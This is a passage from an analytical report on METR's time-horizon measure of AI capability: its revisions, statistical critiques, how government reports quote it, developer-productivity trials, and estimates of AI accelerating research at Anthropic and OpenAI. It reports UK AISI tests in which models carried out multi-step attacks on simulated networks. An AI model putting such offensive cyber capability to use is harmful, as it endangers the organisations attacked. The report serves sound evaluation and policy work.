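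Cotra still concluded that progress had been faster than expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By early March, the best estimate was already halfway to that median. The conclusion holds despite the uncertainty, because even the bottom of the interval was slightly above the roughly five hours measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

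METR also made an error in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme when data are sparse, and corrected it on March 3, 2026. Data are sparsest for the strongest models, so the error probably had the largest effect on the figures that attracted the most attention. METR recorded the correction in a dated list on the chart's page, but briefs and speeches that had already quoted an older value would still contain it. Anyone quoting a horizon therefore needs to give the date of the estimate as well as the name of the model.

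By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, though it occasionally misread complicated instructions and made poor choices on an open-ended research problem. METR (2026) found the results consistent with a model roughly on trend.

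That finding is weaker than it sounds, because results from tests too easy to measure a model's full ability would also be consistent with a model far above the trend. METR's judgment therefore depended heavily on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic that outsiders can't check.

METR's chart omits some leading models. In spring 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon estimate. It has limited staff and gives priority to models that it is assessing for risk. Several months without new points on the chart doesn't necessarily mean that progress has stopped.

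### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. The full title also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had considered likely. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because METR changed its task suite in between.

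To include such long tasks, METR had to rely on estimates for most of the human times in the new suite, which makes the method less convincing than the original. Paying several professionals to spend a week or more on every task would be expensive, and some of them would fail. But if a task estimated at 40 hours actually takes a person 25, the error carries directly into the horizon, and repeating the models' runs doesn't correct it.

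Kinniment and colleagues also introduced a capability index, the MCI. Such an index gives each model a single score based on which tasks it solves. Researchers can usually infer a task's difficulty from the models' results, so they don't need a human completion time for every task, which is an advantage when most of those times are guesses. But the score has no natural unit, so officials can't picture it the way they can picture a week's work.

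Other new tests required judgment. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers might use, and its staff scored the designs. It also asked models to grade philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people.

Reports of the evaluation-design test seem to conflict. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, said that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal reported the same result but also quoted METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar," whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar." The article's own summary contradicts that quotation by saying that no model cleared the bar.

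The most likely explanation is that METR graded the designs on a scale, and a borderline pass was still not good enough for METR to use the evaluation. If so, the models had produced nothing of practical use to METR's researchers, but the best of them had clearly improved within a year. A headline that leaves out the improvement suggests that the models had made no progress, while reporting only the improvement suggests that they can already do this part of a researcher's job.

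METR can estimate a doubling time from hundreds of automatically scored tasks, but the handful of judgment tasks, which staff have to read and grade, is too small to support a trend line. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore the easiest part of the update to quote, even though it describes the kind of work at which models were already strongest.

### Whose two hours?

The choice of human testers affects every horizon. METR's testers are skilled but new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says its times probably overstate how long professionals would take to do similar work in their own jobs. An engineer who knows the code might need 40 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer two hours. For a company choosing between its own engineer and a model, the relevant length is 40 minutes.

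Other choices push the estimates in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed attempts, because testers often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when a tester gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Ignoring it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and the models that solve them look less capable.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis published in late November, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same adjustment applied to GPT-5, its first published horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would become roughly 3 hours or a little more. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between people would move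 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The seven-month doubling time changed by less than 10%, or about three weeks, in every version of the analysis. It is stable because if every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would double too. On a logarithmic scale, all the points would move up by the same distance, so the slope of the line through them would not change.

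An error changes the trend's slope only if it grows or shrinks with task length. METR's author noted that the suite's tasks vary in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even such an error would have little effect on the long-run trend. But Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, pointed out that most of the longer tasks had no measured human completion times, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

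Errors in the human times affect the recent trend more than the long-run one. Suppose the times are correct for the shortest tasks but twice too long for the longest, so that one of the measured doublings is false. Over six years and ten measured doublings, the true doubling time would be 8 months instead of 7.2, an increase of 11%. Over the last 18 months and five measured doublings, it would be 4.5 months instead of 3.6, an increase of 25%.

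METR may also have assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias. Doing so would require METR's data on who attempted which task.

### Tidy tasks

Much of the chart's popularity comes from what people infer from it. People who share it often imply that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, an idea Witkin objects to in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they don't require persuading a colleague or finding out what a client really wants.

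METR agrees with much of this. Its original study found that models did worse on messier tasks, and later work found that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Witkin's objection therefore applies more to how people use the chart than to how METR describes it.

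But a harder problem also affects the slope. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the answers, so METR's automatically scored tasks resemble the ones AI companies use for it. As companies put more effort into this training, horizons on checkable tasks could grow faster than ability on other tasks. The METR author conceded that avoiding this would require making more realistic tasks than the ones companies train on, "which is hard."

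METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides some evidence from other fields. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were all above 50 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields.

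This makes it unlikely that rapid growth is limited to METR's own tasks. It is weaker evidence against the objection about tidy work, because most of these fields also have answers that are easy to check. *METR Time Horizons* notes that progress on Epoch's capability index also became about twice as fast in early 2024, but that index combines benchmark scores, so it may share the same bias. The tasks that employees give to models are a better test, and OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on them than on METR's original suite.

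In some kinds of work, the time a person needs is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for AI. OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate, and METR's author did not know why. METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. If long tasks in a field aren't reliably harder for AI than short ones, a time horizon for that field means very little.

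### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend to fit the results.

They found that difficulty for the models rose fairly steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 20-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

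Their curves also predicted results better. When they repeatedly fitted the curves to some groups of tasks and tested them on the rest, both new methods beat the standard approach on all 12 measures of accuracy, though not always by a clear margin. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models were outside METR's original 95% intervals.

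In March 2026, METR published a note by Alexander Barry on how modeling choices affect the results. Barry found that predictions improved when all models had the same slope, β, and Nguyen and Fithian used that version as their baseline. Barry also fitted a separate, more flexible curve to each model, but these did no better. Nguyen and Fithian's improvement probably came from using one shape for all the models, which gave them far more data to estimate it.

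Nguyen and Fithian's criticism does little to weaken the trend. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, those scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's straight-line assumption had smoothed over the flat region, so the chart tracked ability well even where its values in minutes were wrong. Nguyen and Fithian said they were not challenging the exponential growth.

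For the leading models of 2026, whose horizons are many hours long, the flat region matters mainly for understanding the past, but there could be other flat regions among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian analyzed tasks of up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. Horizons could jump without much gain in ability if week-long tasks are little harder for AI than day-long ones. They could also stall while models continue to improve, if month-long tasks are much harder because they require collaboration or better judgment.

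The METR author raised a more basic difficulty with very long horizons. All the tasks in the suite were self-contained, but most projects that take people months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace a worker who regularly gets feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The suite couldn't show which, because none of its tasks involved working with a person over several exchanges.

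Uncertainty about levels matters less for predicting when models will reach a given horizon than for judging what they can do today. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one month of work (167 hours) about seven months later. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting level would move that date by about four months. If the doubling time instead returns to seven months, reaching 167 hours would take a little over 14 months, still well before 2030. The chart is much less useful to a company deciding whether to give a model a two-day job, since an error of the same size could mean that a 40-hour horizon is really 17 or 92 hours.

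## METR's chart in government documents

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed at a stated rate. Nearly all the tasks involve software, and any forecast based on the measure assumes that the trend will continue. Official documents that cite METR rarely include all of these details, and METR itself left some out when it first presented the measure to the US government.

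### METR's comment on the AI Action Plan

In March 2025, while the US government was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) previewed the time horizon four days before METR published its study. METR wrote that the horizon had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes. If the trend continued, it wrote, AI would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" within five years.

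The projection follows from METR's trend line. Going from 30 minutes to a working month of 167 hours is a 334-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings, which would take just under five years at seven months each. METR also stated that this projection was an extrapolation and that task length meant the time an expert would need.

The comment gave the success rate only as "a given level of reliability," so an official could not have known from it that METR's main measure is based on a 50% success rate. It also didn't mention that the tasks were mostly in software or give a range of uncertainty. Its phrase about human experts suggests that the AI's work is as dependable as an expert's, which a 50% success rate does not establish.

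METR used the projection to support its recommendations that the government set standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, track how far developers had automated their own research, and help AI companies improve their security. These requests are sensible even if AI becomes able to do month-long tasks several years later than projected. Still, the missing details would have helped officials judge how urgent the requests were.

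### The Council of Economic Advisers

In its January 2026 report, the Council of Economic Advisers wrote that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months for six years. It concluded that AI was getting better at managing "larger and larger projects on its own." The text doesn't give a success rate or explain that task length is measured in human working time. The chart's title gives the 50% success rate and the limit to software tasks, and its axis label shows that the times are for a human engineer. Anyone who copies the sentence without the chart loses these details, as with the council's figure for computing power.

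The chart's vertical axis runs from zero to six hours on a linear scale, and the newest model on it, Claude Opus 4.5, is near five. METR's 95% confidence interval for that model extended to more than 20 hours, over three times the height of the chart. The council did not mention any uncertainty. The linear scale also draws attention to the newest models, whose horizons are the least certain.

The text was out of date as well. Citing METR's March 2025 announcement, the council wrote that the best current agents could not carry out substantive projects on their own. In a METR note published the same month as the council's report, one of the time horizon study's main authors wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study (METR, 2026). That is a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At one doubling every seven months, horizons would have grown only 2.4-fold.

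The council's seven-month figure was accurate for the six years that METR had studied. But the council's chart continued past that period, and the newest points were rising about twice as fast. The council made no forecast from the trend, but a reader who extrapolated from the text would have expected much slower progress than the latest data suggested.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest official account of METR's results. More than 100 experts helped produce it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report is meant to inform policymakers and makes no specific recommendations.

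Bengio and colleagues gave the horizon at two success rates, but no numerical range for either horizon. The most capable systems succeeded 50% of the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, but reached 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes. They warned that METR's tasks lacked messy features of real work, such as incomplete information, and that even an 80% success rate was probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings.

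The list of key developments near the front, which busy officials are likely to read first, lacks some of this care. According to the list, agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour. "Reliably" apparently means an 80% success rate, which the report later describes as inadequate for many jobs.

The press release gave a longer task length and no success rate. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AI could now complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours," which is defensible at a 50% success rate. But someone who read only the press release would come away with a task length at least four times the one in the key developments.

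Two forecasts also appear to disagree because they use different success rates. METR had told the US government to expect month-long tasks within five years, while Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend continued. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was about 5.5 times shorter than its horizon at 50%. At that ratio, a 167-hour working month at 50% success corresponds to about 30 hours, or nearly four working days, at 80%. The two forecasts are therefore roughly the same, but an official who saw them without their success rates would think the experts disagreed.

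Bengio and colleagues also included four scenarios for 2030, developed with the OECD. In the slowest, progress stalls and AI can do many tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The scenarios show readers that a continued trend is only one possibility, which neither METR's comment nor the council's report made clear.

An annual report still goes out of date quickly. The two-hour figure came from GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025. By early March 2026, the month after the report came out, METR's estimate for the leading model was about 12 hours, though on a revised set of tasks. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, had acknowledged the problem. It said that the 50% horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That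 is a doubling time of roughly four months, but the full report's projection used seven.

### The Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr made the briefest use of METR's work. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) told business economists that AI was already changing the pace of computer coding, especially at the largest technology firms. A footnote cites METR's study but gives no figure or definition.

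The claim may be true, but the study only weakly supports it, because METR measured which tasks models could complete, not how quickly programmers at those firms worked. The METR author wrote that turning a time horizon into a speedup would require separate data on how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. A model with a long time horizon can still save little time if people have to check everything it produces.

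Federal Reserve staff treated the measure more carefully in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). The paper proposed a set of public indicators for tracking AI's economic effects and put METR's horizon first. It defined the horizon correctly and gave the 50% success rate in the chart's title. It also explained that the tasks are mostly in software and machine learning because AI companies are automating that work first, so economic effects should appear there earliest.

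A note under their chart says the 95% confidence intervals are not shown. This is better than saying nothing about the intervals, as the council did, because a careful reader can look them up. But the chart shows each estimate as a single point, even for recent models whose intervals spanned more than a factor of ten.

Soto and colleagues cautioned that the horizon measures what AI can technically do, not whether using it is worth the money, a distinction that matters greatly to economists. A firm has to pay to fit the AI into its systems and again each time it runs. A model might complete a two-day task and still not be worth using if connecting it to the firm's records takes months.

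The staff note's forecast was much vaguer than its definition, and far too vague to help anyone plan. It said that the horizon was doubling "roughly every several months" and that AI could achieve a full workweek of tasks "within years." METR had already warned in May that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. From 16 hours, a 40-hour week is only 1.3 doublings away, which would take about nine months even at the old seven-month pace. In November, four months after the staff note, METR's update estimated the leading models' horizon at about a working week, though its new tasks make the comparison inexact.

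| Document | Human time explained | Success rate | Limit to software | Uncertainty | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's comment, March 2025 | Yes | Unspecified | No | None | Month-long tasks within five years |
| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | On the chart only | 50%, on the chart only | On the chart only | None | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Yes | 50% and 80% | Yes | In words, without a range | Several days by 2030 |
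| Barr, February 2026 | No | None | Coding only | None | None |
| Soto and colleagues, July 2026 | Yes | 50%, on the chart | Yes | Intervals omitted, with a note | A workweek "within years" |

None of the five documents gives a numerical uncertainty range for any horizon, although METR publishes one with its estimates. The documents more often state the success rate and that the estimates are limited to software, but usually in a title or a later chapter, where a reader looking for one quotable sentence is likely to miss them.

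### Common misreadings

According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review wrote that people often misinterpreted the original chart because its measures were complex. METR corrects most of the misunderstandings on the chart's page, but many readers see the chart elsewhere.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, as METR explains. Many people misread it as the time an AI can work unattended, though a model can run all night without achieving anything. Official wording encourages this mistake. METR's comment to the US government had a heading about AI "carrying out tasks independently over long time horizons," and the council wrote of AI managing projects on its own. The models do work without human help during METR's tasks, but this doesn't show how long they can keep working.

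Another mistake is to treat the horizon as the length of task that people can safely hand over, because at a 50% success rate, half of the tasks of that length will fail. At 80%, the chance of completing five unrelated tasks in a row is about one in three. The METR author wrote that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. People might have to step in half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

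The horizon also doesn't cover every kind of job. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A METR author estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when the best models could handle software tasks lasting hours. Soto and colleagues have a good reason to watch software first, but a Labor Department official can't use the same chart to estimate when AI will affect nurses or electricians.

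A model has some chance of completing tasks several times longer than its horizon, as GPT-5 did with eight-hour tasks. Even specialists sometimes describe the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, as Epoch's page *METR Time Horizons* does. Bengio and colleagues called it the "maximum task duration" at 80% success. The distinction matters most for dangerous capabilities, since a criminal who can try repeatedly may not mind failing most of the time, although trying again helps less when a model keeps failing the same task.

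METR's trend line can't be used to date the arrival of human-level AI, because no point on the chart marks it. A system that could complete any task people can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. METR's comment made it easy to read such a date off the line by putting its projection about month-long tasks in the same part of the document as AI executives' predictions. One executive expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

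The METR author therefore thought there was a good argument that growth would eventually become faster than exponential, though nobody knows when or how sharply. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model with a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. A government that planned around one date from such a model would be relying mostly on someone's choice of setting.

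### A government that runs its own tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run its own tests of frontier AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is based on tests of more than 30 of them. AISI presented the report as the first time it had "put hard numbers" behind what the most advanced systems could do.

AISI measured software ability by fixing the task length and reporting how often models succeeded. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. METR instead fixes the success rate and reports the task length. AISI's result is harder to misquote because nobody can quote it without the success rate. But it stops being informative once models complete nearly all hour-long tasks, while a time horizon can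 keep growing as long as somebody makes longer tasks.

AISI applied METR's method to its own cybersecurity tasks. It found that in early 2023 models had an even chance of completing only tasks shorter than ten minutes, and that by mid-2025 they had the same chance on tasks of more than an hour. AISI gave a doubling time of about eight months "as an estimated upper bound," meaning that progress was at least that fast.

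Even AISI left out some of this detail in its own summary. The executive summary says that performance in some areas was "doubling every eight months" but doesn't mention that this was an upper bound. "Performance" is also too broad, because only the length of the tasks had doubled. AISI was summarizing its own measurement, with no journalist or outside agency involved, so some of the loss comes simply from writing a short summary.

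AISI did better by telling readers not to treat its report as a forecast and by showing trends without ranking developers. However, it withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

AISI's later update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, states a single result in full. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as these resemble the tasks in AISI's test. A policy brief could easily include that sentence, which also gives a detail missing from the American documents, how much computing the model was allowed to use.

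AISI kept the limit low so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understated the models' abilities. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are very few, but the test is clearly too easy to measure a model that never fails them.

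### Should officials watch the slope?

METR advises people who use the chart to pay more attention to the slope than to any model's horizon. ErnestScribbler's analysis showed that measurement errors do affect the slope much less. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose, but the long-run doubling time stayed at exactly 196 days. Part of that stability was built in, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023 and reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which fix the beginning of the line.

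A trend can fit past AI models well and still predict later ones poorly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model, but this check covered only models already in the data. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend.

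AISI's limit on computing may also have made the slope too shallow. Newer models gain more from additional computing than older ones do, so a fixed limit holds back the newest models most. This error would change the estimated doubling time, unlike one that shifts every horizon by the same multiple.

The council and the International AI Safety Report both followed METR's advice in a sense, since both quoted the seven-month doubling time, but that rate still gave their readers too slow a picture. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Starting from half an hour, a horizon would grow in two years to about 5.4 hours at the seven-month rate and to 26 hours, or more than three working days, at the 4.2-month rate. These results differ nearly fivefold, about twice the 2.3-fold change that a systematic error in the human times could cause.

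The advice is therefore sound for someone who wants to know whether progress has been fast, but incomplete for someone planning ahead. An official should quote a doubling time with the years it covers, and give the recent rate next to the long-run one when they differ. The recent rate rests on fewer models and could easily change again, which is a reason to plan for both rates. A steady slope also doesn't mean that each doubling is an equal gain in ability, since Nguyen and Fithian found that models crossed some stretches of task length much more easily than others.

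Some decisions depend on what models can already do. A hospital's security team, for example, needs to know whether a model can break into a network now, and it can't learn that from a doubling time. AISI tested this more directly by having models attack small simulated networks to which they already had initial access. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and in three of ten it completed a second attack that no model had finished before. These networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could break into a well-protected hospital. But a minister can understand them without knowing what a logistic curve is, and they are a good reason to improve the hospital's defenses without waiting to settle how fast the horizon is doubling.

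## Tests of AI on real work

In 2025, METR tested how much time AI saves people in their own jobs, which its time horizons don't measure. Experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI, a result that seemed to conflict with METR's chart of time horizons.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 16 developers who had long worked on major open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers chose tasks from their own to-do lists and split large ones into pieces of an hour or two, which gave 246 tasks. They estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

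The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on the tasks by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than one from comparing people who use AI with people who don't. If the developers had decided when to use AI, they might have saved it for their hardest tasks, which alone would have made AI look slow.

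The trial had only 16 participants, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. All of them knew their code well, so the trial couldn't show how AI affects beginners, or the same developers on unfamiliar code. It also covered only the AI tools available from February to June 2025. Developers chose which tasks to submit for randomization. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant admitted to holding back tasks that felt too daunting to do without AI, and large open-ended ones on which AI might have helped more. The participant also warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

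People cited the trial for much longer than that. The Star reported that AI skeptics treated it as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype. In June 2026, a year after the trial's last data were collected, a witness from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, described it to the Senate Banking Committee. In the testimony, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) gave the number of developers and tasks and called the study more limited than others. Rinehart also covered three field experiments in which developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

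That is a fair summary of the research as it stood in 2025. Rinehart then concluded that AI "has real limits, especially at the upper end of the skill distribution." The trial included no less-skilled developers, so it can't show whether the slowdown came from the developers' skill or from how well they knew their code. The passage also leaves out METR's follow-up, which had been public for more than three months by then.

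The trial's finding that developers misjudged how much time AI saved them has held up better than its finding that AI slowed them down. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because of earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, a commenter cited the trial as a reason to doubt Anthropic employees' reports that AI had doubled their productivity.

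METR (2026) also ran a survey, in which the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different people and value is not the same as speed. METR had tentative doubts about the size of the reported gains.

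### The follow-up

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the original trial. METR (2026) published the results in February. In the table, a minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | A one-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
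| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

The Star's article wrongly reported that METR now put the real effect at "a speedup of about 20%." The closest figure METR gave is 18%, for ten returning developers, and its uncertainty interval includes no effect. For the new developers, who made up most of the sample, the figure was 4%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, puts the overall speedup at 6%. That estimate reaches 20% only under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a large effect.

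METR thought its estimates of AI's benefit were probably too low, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were dropping out. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks, and one said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

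Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, or 22% overall. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, METR measures a saving of 5%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, and then couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster. METR made a stronger claim in its quarterly progress report, writing that the new data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration." Its interviews with developers make that plausible, but the measured times are not enough to establish it.

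Some later accounts understated the follow-up's result, and others overstated it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review from August, reported that the estimate for the original developers was "essentially unchanged," when it had gone from a slowdown to a speedup. METR's wording probably caused the mistake, because a reader could easily take "a speedup of -18%" for a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrected posts that presented the same number as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Other people missed the update or heard of it late. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) says that news of the original result was "all over the place," but that the post's writer had only just found the February correction.

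### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR has since turned to other kinds of evidence, including data from inside an AI company. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data.

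METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's benchmark-based capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate measures how quickly test scores rise on well-specified tasks, rather than hours saved or research projects finished.

The figure also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR suggested that the lower number may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by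 a return to the old pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on the unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic redacted the reasons for this guess, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

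The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The public numbers don't settle the question, since the central estimate is just under 2 and the interval extends well to either side.

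Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Suppose half of progress used to come from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the experiments don't speed up, tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement takes nine times the labor. Cotra allows for four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find.

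Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. That agreement deserves little weight because the developers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it would be much lower if experiments mattered less than labor.

Kwa (2026) used the amount of code produced to study the same question. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa's models all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

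Most people will have seen the assessment in a shorter form. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarizes it by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago. METR did not measure how often new models come out or how much employees do in a day, though a reader could take the phrase to mean that either had doubled.

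### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents complete tasks from the company's researchers. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents' success rate was highest for monitoring training runs, at 79%, and only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

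These are real tasks, which is a great advantage over a benchmark, but they are not a random sample, because researchers choose tasks they think an agent can do. As agents improve, researchers presumably give them harder work, which holds the success rate down.

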